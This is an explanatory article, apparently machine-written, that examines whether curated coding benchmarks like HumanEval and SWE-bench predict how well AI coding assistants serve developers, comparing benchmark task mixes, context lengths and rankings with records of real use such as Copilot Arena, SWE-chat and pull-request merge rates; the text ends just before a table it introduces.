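# Do coding benchmarks predict how well AI assistants serve developers in real use?

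## How coding benchmarks and records of real use are made

AI coding assistants are programs that use a large language model to write, explain and change software. Some suggest the next few lines while a developer types. Others, called coding agents, take a request in plain words, then read files, run commands and edit code over many steps to carry it out. Curated benchmarks are fixed sets of coding tasks that researchers choose and check in advance and that a computer marks automatically. The companies that make the models publish their scores on these benchmarks, and leaderboards rank the models by score.

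A developer choosing an assistant usually first sees a benchmark ranking or a claim based on one. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model the best for software engineering to date. Anthropic makes a similar claim about a newer model on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The developer wants to know whether the higher-ranked model will also serve them better on their own code and tasks. Answering that takes some knowledge of how people build benchmarks and what records exist of assistants in real use.

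### Short functions with tests

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, the best-known early benchmark, which consists of 164 hand-written Python problems. For each problem, the model gets the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do, and has to write the rest. Automated tests, 7.7 per problem on average, then check the code. Benchmarks like this are called function-level tests because each task is to write one short, self-contained function.

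One of the problems asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers at even positions in a list of whole numbers. Python counts positions from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 5 + 7 = 12. One line of code is enough to solve it, but Codex, the model Chen and colleagues introduced, got it right in about 17% of its attempts. It succeeded 90% of the time on an easier problem, adding one to every number in a list, and about 0.5% of the time on a problem about unscrambling a string.

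Chen and colleagues wrote the problems themselves because Codex had been trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which includes solutions to many existing programming puzzles. They marked answers by running them rather than comparing their text with a reference solution, because wrong programs often look more like the reference than correct ones do. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced a companion benchmark, MBPP, the same year, with shorter tasks and more of them. *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) describes MBPP as 974 tasks that an entry-level programmer should be able to solve, with three tests for each.

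Models give different answers to the same problem from one attempt to the next, so a score has to specify how many attempts count. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass. They then work out what would happen if someone picked k of those n answers at random:

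pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k picks come from the failures, and one minus the fraction is the chance that at least one pick succeeds. The benchmark score is the average of that chance over all problems.

If c = 3 of n = 10 answers pass, the fraction for k = 1 is 7/10, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share of answers that passed. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five answers and 21 ways to pick five failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues warn against computing pass@5 as 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83, because this treats 0.30 as the exact chance of success and produces a biased estimate that is too low on average.

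Pass@k scores depend heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts and needed only one success. A developer can benefit from the extra attempts only if they already have tests that identify a correct answer, and someone who wants the next few lines of a program rarely does. Pass@1 is closer to normal use, and most current coding benchmarks report it.

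HumanEval can no longer rank leading models. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that frontier models score 95% or higher on both HumanEval and MBPP, and that most of the remaining errors come from faults in the problems.

### Repairs to real projects

The benchmarks that replaced earlier ones draw on the history of real software projects. Open-source projects keep their code in repositories, many of them on GitHub. Someone who finds a bug or wants a feature files a written report called an issue. Someone else then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge or reject it. When a merged pull request resolves an issue, a benchmark builder can use the issue as a problem and the pull request as its known solution.

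Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, a sign that the contributor had written a check for the fix. Then they ran those tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept a task only if at least one test failed before and passed after. These fail-to-pass tests are the main check on whether a model has solved the problem. The filters left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests.

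OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of an issue in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, which reports that a function named kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The model gets this report and the whole codebase, but not the tests, and must find and edit the faulty code. The fail-to-pass test then calls kernS on the same input and checks that it returns the right expression. A second group of tests, which passed before the fix, must still pass, so a repair that breaks something else does not count.

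Unlike HumanEval, SWE-bench requires a model to search a large codebase for the code to change, though the fix itself may be small. The average issue is 195 words long. The average codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and the human fix changed an average of 33 lines. In 2023, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues, the most of any model Jimenez and colleagues tested.

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of those failures. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers assigned to each. A task was removed if any of the three saw a serious problem in its description or tests, which eliminated 68.3% of the sample. The result was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks whose leaderboard became the standard one. The set leans toward quick repairs. The screeners estimated that a developer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for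 196 of the tasks and more than an hour for only 45. Michels and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 had reached a score of 95.0% by June 2026.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to have longer tasks that models were less likely to have seen in training. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three parts. Anyone can download the 731 public tasks. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, keeps another 858 private so that it can check later whether models have overfitted to the public ones. The last 276 come from startups' private code, which Scale AI paid for. The open repositories all have licences that make it legally awkward for a company to train a commercial model on their code. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that the public tasks cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

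Deng and colleagues excluded small edits from SWE-Bench Pro, and its average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. But they also made the instructions more complete than a real issue usually is. People rewrote each problem statement, added a list of requirements based on the tests and, where needed, gave the exact names of the functions that the tests would call. This keeps the marking fair, since a model cannot guess a name that appears only in the tests. With this added detail, SWE-Bench Pro mostly measures how well a model implements a detailed specification. Deng and colleagues note that real tasks can be under-specified and may require some exploration first.

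Each of these scores measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and context. A developer who uses the top-ranked model in a different product is therefore using a different system from the one tested. The harness can change the score greatly. OpenAI found that published scores for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a better one.

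The benchmarks reported for new models change quickly. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of flawed tests and signs that models had seen the tasks in training (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*). It now estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). For GPT-6 Astra, the company reported 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1, according to InfoQ (2026). *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, still used SWE-Bench Pro in August 2026, alongside SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine languages other than Python. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists related benchmarks that add screenshots or ask for new features. Most of these issue-derived benchmarks keep the SWE-bench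 format of a repository, a written problem and tests that check the solution.

### Four records of real use

None of the benchmarks described so far involves a developer at work. Evidence about real use comes from four other sources, each of which leaves out some developers or some of their work.

The most direct evidence of which model developers prefer comes from paired preferences, where a person sees the output of two models and picks one. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected these through a free extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. The extension sends the developer's current file to two models and shows both suggested completions, one above the other. The developer presses tab to accept the upper one or shift-tab to accept the lower one, which counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. A developer who likes neither can keep typing without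 voting. In three months, the extension gathered 11,604 votes on 10 models from 1,642 users.

A plain win rate would be a poor way to rank the ten. The extension favours pairs of models that respond quickly, to keep the wait short, so some models face tougher opponents than others. Chi and colleagues therefore used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning contests between pairs into a single ranking. It gives every model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

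P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

The chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths, so two models of equal strength each win half the time. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the votes shows how far off each strength might be.

DeepSeek Coder ranked first in Copilot Arena with a strength of 0.07, and GPT-4o mini ranked last with −0.15. By the formula, this gap of 0.22 means DeepSeek Coder would beat GPT-4o mini about 55% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked second at 0.06, too close to DeepSeek Coder to tell from the data which is stronger.

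Part of that narrow spread probably comes from users' habit of taking the upper suggestion, which they did 86% of the time. Because the extension placed the models at random, the habit could not favour any model, but votes that go to the upper suggestion whatever it contains split evenly between the models and pull every win rate toward one half. The users were also volunteers who wanted free access to good models and put up with a slower tool than the commercial ones. Half of the votes came within seven seconds, which is enough time to read a few lines but hardly enough to run them, so a vote records that a suggestion looked useful. The votes are still one of the few measurements that compare many models on developers' own code, and the resulting ranking differed from those of existing benchmarks.

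Product telemetry is far larger. Coding tools and company systems automatically log data such as the suggestions people accept, the changes they merge and the time they spend on review. Michels and colleagues cite a panel run by the analytics company Faros AI that covers 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Telemetry records real work and doesn't require developers to volunteer opinions. But the firms that hold the data choose what to publish, and many of them sell the tools in question. The figures also tend to measure volume. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, and Michels and colleagues treat such figures as evidence of adoption, since they do not show that anyone finished sooner. Telemetry is also hard to use for comparing models because developers choose which model to use. If they save the strongest one for their hardest problems, its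 record may understate its ability.

A session is one conversation between a developer and an assistant, including everything the assistant did. Shared session logs contain the conversation itself, which telemetry usually omits. The largest public collection is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which comes from developers who installed a logging tool made by the company Entire.io and published the logs with their code. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with 229,000 requests from users and 2 million actions by assistants.

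These are early adopters working in public. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, and about 69% involve a single product, Claude Code. A more serious gap is that sessions people abandoned entirely tend to be missing, because the tool publishes a log only when the developer commits some code. Baumann and colleagues estimated the possible effect using an AI model's ratings of each session's success from 0 to 100, which averaged 73.2. If abandoned sessions made up 10% of the true total and each scored zero, the average would drop to 65.9, and at 30% to 51.2. The real share is unknown. The collection also changes quickly as it grows. In the April 2026 release, 44.3% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' commits, compared with 59.4% in the September release. Better tools or a different mix of users could explain the increase.

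The last source is public pull requests. Researchers can search GitHub for changes that coding agents proposed and calculate the share that projects accepted, called the merge rate. Acceptance matters in practice because someone responsible for the code decided to take the change. However, a pull request contains the finished proposal, without the attempts the developer threw away first. Baumann and colleagues compared existing datasets and found that AIDev, a large collection of these pull requests, includes neither the developers' prompts nor the steps the agent took. A rejection can also have little to do with quality. Michels and colleagues note that the Rust project bans "vibecoded" contributions outright, so it could reject an agent's pull request on policy alone.

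### What "predict" can mean

The question of whether benchmarks predict real use can mean any of three things, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

One question is whether a model that solves 70% of a benchmark will also solve about 70% of the tasks a developer gives it. Results from SWE-Bench Pro give reason to doubt this. Deng and colleagues published results for two models on both its public tasks and tasks from startups' private code. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the private ones, and GPT-5 at its high setting solved 41.8% and 15.7%. The limits on steps and cost varied between runs, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, a score that can drop this far between two parts of the same benchmark is a weak guide to the success rate a developer will see at work.

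Someone choosing between products mostly needs to know which models are better than others. A benchmark could overstate every model's success rate and still rank the models correctly. In the same pair of results, Claude Sonnet 4 led on the public tasks by less than one percentage point, or six or seven tasks out of 731, while GPT-5 led clearly on the private code. The public lead was too small to mean much, which is common near the top of a leaderboard.

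The usual measure of how well two orders agree is Spearman's rank correlation coefficient. It runs from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, through 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the number of places a model moves between the two lists. Suppose that a benchmark ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and that developers rank them B, A, D, C, E. Four models have moved by one place and E has stayed put, so the squares add up to 4. The coefficient is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

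With only five models, a coefficient of 0.8 is not strong evidence of agreement. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and eight of those match A, B, C, D, E at least this closely, so a random order would score 0.8 or higher one time in fifteen. The coefficient also gives every place in the ranking the same weight, so it can be high even when the two rankings put different models first. In this example, a developer who trusts the benchmark picks A, while the people who used all five models prefer B.

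Even a benchmark that ranks models correctly doesn't show how much more a developer would finish, or how much less they would have to fix, after upgrading to a higher-scoring model. The software vendor Vellum points out that in OpenAI's own table, GPT-6 Astra scores 74.1% on DeepSWE and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scores 72.7%. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so the difference is fewer than two tasks. A gap of ten or twenty points would be more convincing, but it would still be a gap in solved test problems. Measuring the benefit of an upgrade requires comparing the finished work of similar developers using the old and new models, ideally assigned at random.

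## What developers ask for compared with what benchmarks test

A benchmark score is an average over the tasks its builders chose. If developers mostly ask for other things, the model with the highest score may not be the best one for them. This is more likely when the two sets of tasks differ a lot, and less likely if models that are good at one kind of task are also good at the others.

### Task mixes in benchmarks and in use

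In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) used the same labels to sort the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and about 14,000 messages that developers had sent to a coding agent. The researchers work at JetBrains, which makes the code editors that include the agent. New features and bug fixes made up 93.8% of the benchmark (54.7% and 39.1%) but only 44.8% of the messages (18.9% and 25.9%). In the other messages, developers asked the agent to explain code, plan or review a change, tidy up code that already worked, or run something. The message shares appear to cover all 4,782 sessions in the sample, half of which contain a single message, because the researchers report them before narrowing their analysis to sessions with at least three messages.

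Other records show a similar spread of requests, though each uses its own categories and counts something different. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 74,998 messages to Cursor and GitHub Copilot from 899 developers who kept their chat histories in public repositories. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Harvest, a benchmark that Meta builds from requests its developers typed to an assistant. The table lists these alongside SWE-chat, the public collection of sessions, and Copilot Arena, the extension that collects votes on code completions.

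| Record | What the shares count | Main shares |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (Slinko and colleagues) | Tasks | New features 54.7%, bug fixes 39.1% |
| JetBrains editors (Slinko and colleagues) | Messages | Bug fixes 25.9%, new features 18.9% |
| Cursor and GitHub Copilot (Tang and colleagues) | Messages, which can have several labels | Changes to existing code 24.8%, reports of failures 24.0%, questions 19.2%, new code 5.9% |
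| SWE-chat (Baumann and colleagues) | Messages | Understanding code 18.2%, version control 12.6%, new code 12.1%, debugging 12.1%, other 31.5% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Sessions | Fixing code 26%, building something new 25%, operating software 17%, planning or exploring 14%, analysis or prose 13% |
| Copilot Arena (Chi and colleagues) | Code that users were editing | Algorithm design 18% |
| Harvest (Jha and colleagues) | Tasks that passed Meta's filters | No type above 25% |

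Function-level tests differ the most from what developers ask for. Every HumanEval problem involves writing a new function, but only 5.9% of the messages in *Programming by Chat* were requests for new code. Four times as many were requests to change existing or half-finished code. Requests for new code made up 12.8% of messages in sessions of up to three messages and 4.7% in longer ones. The subjects differ too. Function-level tests and coding competitions consist mostly of algorithm problems, which make up less than a fifth of Copilot Arena's data. Its users also worked on web pages, server code, data processing, games and machine learning.

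Issue-derived benchmarks are closer to what developers ask for, since they start from existing code, but they leave out questions about code. One developer in *Programming by Chat* asked how a system determined an icon's latitude and longitude. The right response is an explanation, which a fail-to-pass test cannot grade. In SWE-chat, help understanding code was the most common specific request.

A repair benchmark would not detect that an agent gives people confusing or incomplete explanations of a system if the agent can still find the right line to change. Such a benchmark may also test comprehension, since a model has to understand code to fix it, and usage data from Cursor gives this some support. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter on software engineering, about 90% of the tokens (pieces of text that a model reads and writes) Cursor processes are input, excluding cached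 text, and most of that input is existing code and documentation. Reading therefore takes up much of an agent's work whatever the request.

Benchmarks like SWE-bench also leave out much of the work that surrounds writing code. Anthropic classified 17% of Claude Code sessions as operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it. About one in ten messages in *Programming by Chat* told the assistant to run a command or use a development tool. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, found enough of this work to describe Codex as a general technical assistant. Terminal-Bench uses command-line tasks and covers more of this work than SWE-Bench Pro does.

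Harvest contains a filtered sample of developers' requests. Its largest categories are refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, and new features, followed by bug fixes. Jha and colleagues kept only requests that tests could check and that a developer had made in a single message. They started with tens of thousands of code changes and ended with 132 tasks. They deliberately excluded explanations and documentation, so Meta's developers probably ask for a wider range of things than Harvest contains.

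### How a message gets its label

Sorting 75,000 messages by hand is impractical, so researchers write a definition of each category and have a language model apply it. At JetBrains, the model classified messages one at a time, assigning each a single type from a list of 16. If a message contained several requests, the model had to classify it by the main one.

The studies classify the same message differently. If a developer pastes in an error log and types nothing else, the message is a request for a bug fix under JetBrains' rules. Tang and colleagues put it in a category for pasted logs, which they count as reports of failure. In SWE-chat it would fall under debugging, which includes both finding a fault and repairing it, while JetBrains separates the two. JetBrains' 25.9% for bug fixes and SWE-chat's 12.1% for debugging therefore measure different things.

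The "other" category in SWE-chat is large partly because its classifier uses only the text of each message. A reply like "yes, the second one" is impossible to classify without the conversation before it. Tang and colleagues also gave their classifier the previous exchange, and they had a separate category for messages that only tell the assistant to carry on, which made up 5.5% of the total.

Classifiers often disagree. Slinko and colleagues had three models label the same 100 sessions, and any two models agreed on 76.1% of the labels on average. This measures only consistency, because the researchers had no human labels to check against. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues had two people label 90 messages separately, and they agreed on 68, or 75.6%. The best model then matched the labels the two people had settled on for 76 messages out of 100. People disagree about as often as the models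 do, so much of the disagreement probably comes from messages that fit more than one category. Jha and colleagues' classifier agreed with people 87% of the time on a simpler question, whether tests could check a request at all.

Errors of this size could change which category ranks first, but they cannot explain the gap between SWE-Bench Pro and JetBrains' sessions. Even if a quarter of developers' messages were mislabeled, and all of those were really feature requests or bug fixes, the true combined share of those two categories would be about 70%, still far below SWE-Bench Pro's 93.8%.

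### Why there is no single real mix

Slinko and colleagues also ran their classifier on three public collections of sessions, again using only sessions with at least three messages. The mix of requests differed between the collections even though the labels were the same. The chats from *Programming by Chat* were the most like JetBrains' own sessions but had more planning. Instructions to run things and other short operational messages dominated DataClaw, a set of sessions that users of coding agents chose to share. Running things and planning were the largest categories in SWE-chat.

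The products probably explain part of this. Most SWE-chat sessions come from Claude Code, which people often use in a terminal, where it is natural to ask the assistant to run a command. Tang and colleagues studied assistants inside code editors and excluded 1,705 sessions with command-line agents, partly because people hand those agents whole tasks. The users also differ. About two thirds of the repositories in *Programming by Chat* have a single contributor, whereas Harvest comes from the shared codebase of a very large company.

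Researchers who study the same collection can reach different results about what developers ask for. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that understanding code was the most common specific request, while Slinko and colleagues found mostly execution and planning. The samples differed because Slinko and colleagues used only longer sessions. The categories also differed, since Baumann and colleagues had none for planning or for running commands in general and so must have counted many of these requests as "other".

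The unit of counting can matter just as much. If one person sends 90 requests to run commands and nine people each send ten requests for explanations, the two kinds of request are equally common when counted by message. *The Shift to Agentic AI* calculates each user's mix of requests and averages over users, which would put explanations at 90% in this example. Counting by message works for measuring the load on the system, and averaging over users works for describing a typical person.

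Counting messages also gives a quick question the same weight as an hour of programming. Baumann and colleagues report that agents worked for an average of 6.3 minutes after a request to write code and 3.5 minutes after a request to explain or test it. If each type of request matched its group's average, new code would take more of the agents' time in SWE-chat than explanations, even though developers ask for new code a third less often. SWE-Bench Pro may therefore be more relevant to developers who care most about long jobs than the message counts suggest.

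The mix of tasks developers bring to AI assistants also changes quickly. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%. Writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic sells Claude Code and used its own model to label the sessions, but labelling would not easily explain such a large shift when the definitions stayed the same. The shift may reflect better models, new kinds of users or both. A benchmark that matched the mix in October would have been out of date by April.

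Slinko and colleagues conclude that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that benchmark builders should say whose work they want to imitate and measure that work. Their own attempt, SWE-TaskFlow, adds questions about the code to SWE-Bench Pro tasks and splits the instructions into several messages.

Even if a benchmark matched the share of each task type in developers' requests, the tasks within a type would still differ. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks, two consisting mainly of bug fixes and three mainly of new features. The three feature benchmarks test quite different work. FEA-Bench uses changes that add functions or classes, while FeatBench uses only changes to existing functions. FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines from a working program, and the agent must restore the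 lost functionality.

To measure such differences, they scored each task's reference solution on three scales. Spread is based on how much of the project's directory tree the change reaches. Novelty is lines added divided by total lines added and removed, so a change that only adds code scores 1 and one that replaces lines one for one scores 0.5. Centrality combines how much other code is connected to the affected parts, how often people have changed those parts recently, and how large and complex they are. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two scales. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite, the two sets of bug fixes, differed on all three. The agents tended to succeed on changes with low spread and low centrality, so a team whose bugs are in heavily used shared code can expect a lower success rate than a bug-fix benchmark suggests.

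### How a different mix can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A solves 90% of algorithm problems and 50% of everyday programming tasks, while model B solves 80% and 60%. On a benchmark where 90% of the tasks are algorithm problems, A scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 and B scores 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78. If algorithm problems make up only 18% of the tasks, as they do in Copilot Arena, A scores 0.18 × 90 + 0.82 × 50 = 57.2 and B scores 0.18 × 80 + 0.82 × 60 = 63.6. The change in task mix alone moves B from 8 points behind A to 6.4 points ahead.

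This can happen only if each model is better than the other at one type of task. If B solved 80% of algorithm problems and 45% of everyday tasks, A would lead on both, and no mix of tasks would rank B first. If A leads by a points on algorithm problems and B leads by b points on everyday tasks, they tie when algorithm problems make up b / (a + b) of the mix. In the earlier example both leads are ten points, so the ranking changes at 50%.

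A developer can make this calculation only for types of task that a benchmark includes. SWE-Bench Pro includes almost no tasks like the 55.2% of JetBrains messages that ask for neither a feature nor a fix. If a model leads by five points on features and fixes, that adds 5 × 0.448, or about 2.2 points, to its average over all messages. A deficit of 4.1 points on everything else would cancel that gain, and the benchmark gives little evidence of whether such a deficit exists.

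### Whether models' strengths differ by task type

Copilot Arena is one of the few tests on developers' own code. Chi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to categorize the code that users were editing, then compared each model pair's win rate on front-end and back-end web code with its win rate on algorithm design. They called a change of more than 16.6 percentage points substantial. Of the 45 pairs among ten models, 14 (31.1%) changed by that much. When they split the votes by context length instead, 17.8% of pairs changed substantially, and when they split them by programming language, 6.7% did.

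The threshold of 0.166 is the 90th percentile of the changes that Chi and colleagues observed, not a significance test. Some pairs would exceed it even if every model were equally good at web code and algorithms. Judging the result requires an estimate of how much win rates would change by chance.

If the 11,604 votes were spread evenly, each of the 45 pairs would have about 258. A slice with 20% of the votes would then have about 50 per pair, and algorithm design would have slightly fewer. With 50 votes, a win rate near one half has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 0.07. The difference between two such slices has a standard error of √(0.07² + 0.07²), or about 0.10. The threshold is therefore 1.7 standard errors from zero, and about one pair in ten would pass it by chance alone. That is four or five pairs, compared with the 14 that Chi and colleagues found.

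The excess is less convincing because the votes were not evenly spread, since the extension favoured fast pairs. A pair with 100 votes would have about 20 in each slice and a standard error of about 0.16, and nearly 30% of such pairs would pass the threshold by chance. Users could also refuse to share their code, and their votes could not then be sorted by task. The task slices may therefore be smaller than the total suggests. This makes them harder to compare with the slices by context length or language, because the extension logged context length and language for every vote.

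Users chose the upper suggestion in 86% of votes, which is another reason to doubt that all fourteen changes are real. A model that won every time it was in the upper position, which is half the time, and also got every vote for a lower suggestion would win 50% + 14% = 64% of its votes. If users favored the upper suggestion equally in every pair and slice, true win rates could range only from 36% to 64%. A real change of 16.6 points would cover more than half of that range and would always change which of the two models wins. If all fourteen changes were real, web code and algorithm design would put almost a third of the pairs in opposite orders. That is possible, but random variation probably produced a good part of the changes.

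Chi and colleagues suggest that training on competition-style problems has made some models look better than they are, especially small ones. The results across models don't settle whether this is right. GPT-4o mini fits the suggestion, because on web code it lost ground against three models and gained on one. But Llama 3.1 405B lost ground against four models, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B gained on four. The study gives some evidence that models' strengths differ by type of task, but it doesn't show how large the differences are, and it covers only code completion and models that are now old.

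Pull requests provide evidence about newer tools, though they reflect whole products rather than models alone. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), Codex had the highest acceptance rates for bug fixes (83.0%) and refactoring (74.3%), while Claude Code and Cursor each led on certain other types of task. Differences like these could reverse a ranking when the mix of tasks changes, but only six of the 64 comparisons between two agents on one type of task were statistically significant, so some of the changes in order may be chance. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found a more consistent order, with Codex ahead on most types of task.

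*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked only at changes meant to make software faster, and split them by kind of project. In software libraries, maintainers accepted 87% of these changes from Codex, 68% from GitHub Copilot, 17% from Cursor and 9% from Devin. In the other kinds of project combined, they accepted 81% from Codex, 43% from Copilot, 35% from Cursor and 29% from Devin. The assistants ranked in the same order in both groups, though the gaps between them were very different.

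None of these studies assigned agents to tasks at random. Developers chose which agent to use and on which project, so the agents did different work. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests were fixes, a larger share than for any other agent. An agent could also lead on every kind of task because its users were more skilled or because the projects they worked on accepted pull requests more readily. Still, the results suggest that an agent with a large overall lead tends to keep it across most kinds of work. The mix of tasks is more likely to affect which model ranks higher when their scores are close, as they usually are at the top of a leaderboard.

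## Context length and the size of the codebase

A model's context is the code and text it receives or gathers before it answers. In a function-level test, this is a few lines. A developer in a real project may have a long file open, and a coding agent may read dozens of files before it changes one. If some models handle long contexts much better than others, a benchmark with short contexts could rank them in the wrong order.

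### Input lengths in the editor

Chi and colleagues compared the length of inputs in Copilot Arena with those in several other collections. LiveCodeBench and LiveBench take many of their coding problems from competitions. BigCodeBench tasks require code that calls software libraries. In SAFIM, the model has to restore pieces of code removed from GitHub files. Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer, and the comparison includes only its coding questions.

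| Collection | Median length (characters) | 95th percentile (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 400 | 900 |
| BigCodeBench | 1,100 | 1,900 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,400 | 2,500 |
| LiveBench | 2,300 | 3,900 |
| SAFIM | 3,000 | 5,900 |
| Chatbot Arena, coding questions | 1,400 | 7,800 |
| Copilot Arena | 1,600 | 18,000 |

Half of the inputs from developers' editors in Copilot Arena fit in 1,600 characters, or about forty lines of code, which is shorter than the median input in LiveBench or SAFIM. But one in twenty Copilot Arena inputs had more than 18,000 characters, eleven times the median. In the five benchmarks, the 95th percentile is only about twice the median, so a model that did well on short files and badly on long ones would lose almost no points on any of them.

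Even 18,000 characters probably understates how much code was relevant. The extension sent only the file the developer was editing, up to 8,000 tokens (a token of code is usually three or four characters). Nearly all files fit within that limit, but a function often depends on code in other files, which the models did not receive.

Chi and colleagues tested whether length affected users' preferences by comparing each pair of models' win rate on the longest fifth of inputs with its win rate on the shortest fifth. The win rate changed by more than 16.6 percentage points for eight of the 45 pairs, but chance alone would produce at least four or five such changes. Some of the changes make sense. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google designed for long contexts, did better against three models on long inputs, and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B did worse against three. This is weak evidence that length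 affects the order of models, and it comes from ten models that all date from 2024.

### Completing code in the middle of a file

Most Copilot Arena requests were fill-in-the-middle tasks, where code already exists before and after the point of completion. The model has to write only the missing part, and its last line has to fit the code that follows. HumanEval has no such tasks, and they make up only 2.6% of the coding questions in Chatbot Arena.

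The chat models of 2024 were almost unusable for filling gaps in code at first, mainly because of formatting. They had learned to write text from beginning to end, and they tended to repeat code that was already in the file. In one test, GPT-4o mini had to complete a function that checks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. Its answer evidently addressed the task but did not fit into the gap. The finished function contained "balance = balance += op", which is not valid Python, and the condition "balance < 0" appeared twice in a row.

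Chi and colleagues solved most of this with a different prompt. They told the model to repeat the end of the code before the gap at the start of its answer, and the start of the code after the gap at the end. A program then deleted the repeated parts. They tested this on 1,640 problems made by removing random stretches of code from HumanEval solutions. With one common prompt layout, the new instructions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49.0%. Across nine models and four layouts, they helped in 93% of cases.

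The new prompt also changed the order of the models. With that same layout, Gemini 1.5 Pro had ranked first of the nine at 62.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet third. With the new prompt, Claude ranked first and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to fifth at 56.1%. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.58. The models' knowledge of programming had not changed, so a ranking on fill-in-the-middle tasks can depend heavily on the prompt the tool uses.

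Once the prompt had dealt with the formatting, fill-in-the-middle seems to have mattered less to users. Results for seven of the 45 model pairs (15.6%) changed by more than 16.6 points between requests with code on both sides of the gap and requests with code only before it. DeepSeek Coder, Codestral and Qwen 2.5 Coder were trained specifically for the task but gained no clear advantage from it. Chi and colleagues also tried DeepSeek Coder as an ordinary chat model with the new prompt, and its estimated strength was 0.06, compared with 0.07 when it used its fill-in-the-middle training. They collected few votes for the chat version, though, and its true strength could lie anywhere from −0.04 to 0.15, a range that includes the estimates for half of the ten models.

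These results apply mainly to autocomplete. Many coding agents instead edit a file by specifying the text to replace and its replacement, so they don't have to fit code into a gap.

### Highlighted code and cursor position

Editors can also show a model which part of a file the developer is working on. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied requests in which a developer highlights some code and types a short instruction for changing it. The median highlight was 138 tokens long, about 3% of a typical file of around 4,500 tokens.

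Sometimes the instruction makes no sense without this information. One developer typed only "remove" and wanted working versions of two faulty functions in the file, remove_vertex and remove_edge. The instruction could also mean deleting a class or a function, but the developer had highlighted no code to delete.

To measure how much such clues help, Chi and colleagues gave seven models three versions of the same 540 editing problems. One version included only the instruction and the whole file, another added the highlighted code, and the third added both the highlighted code and the cursor position. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

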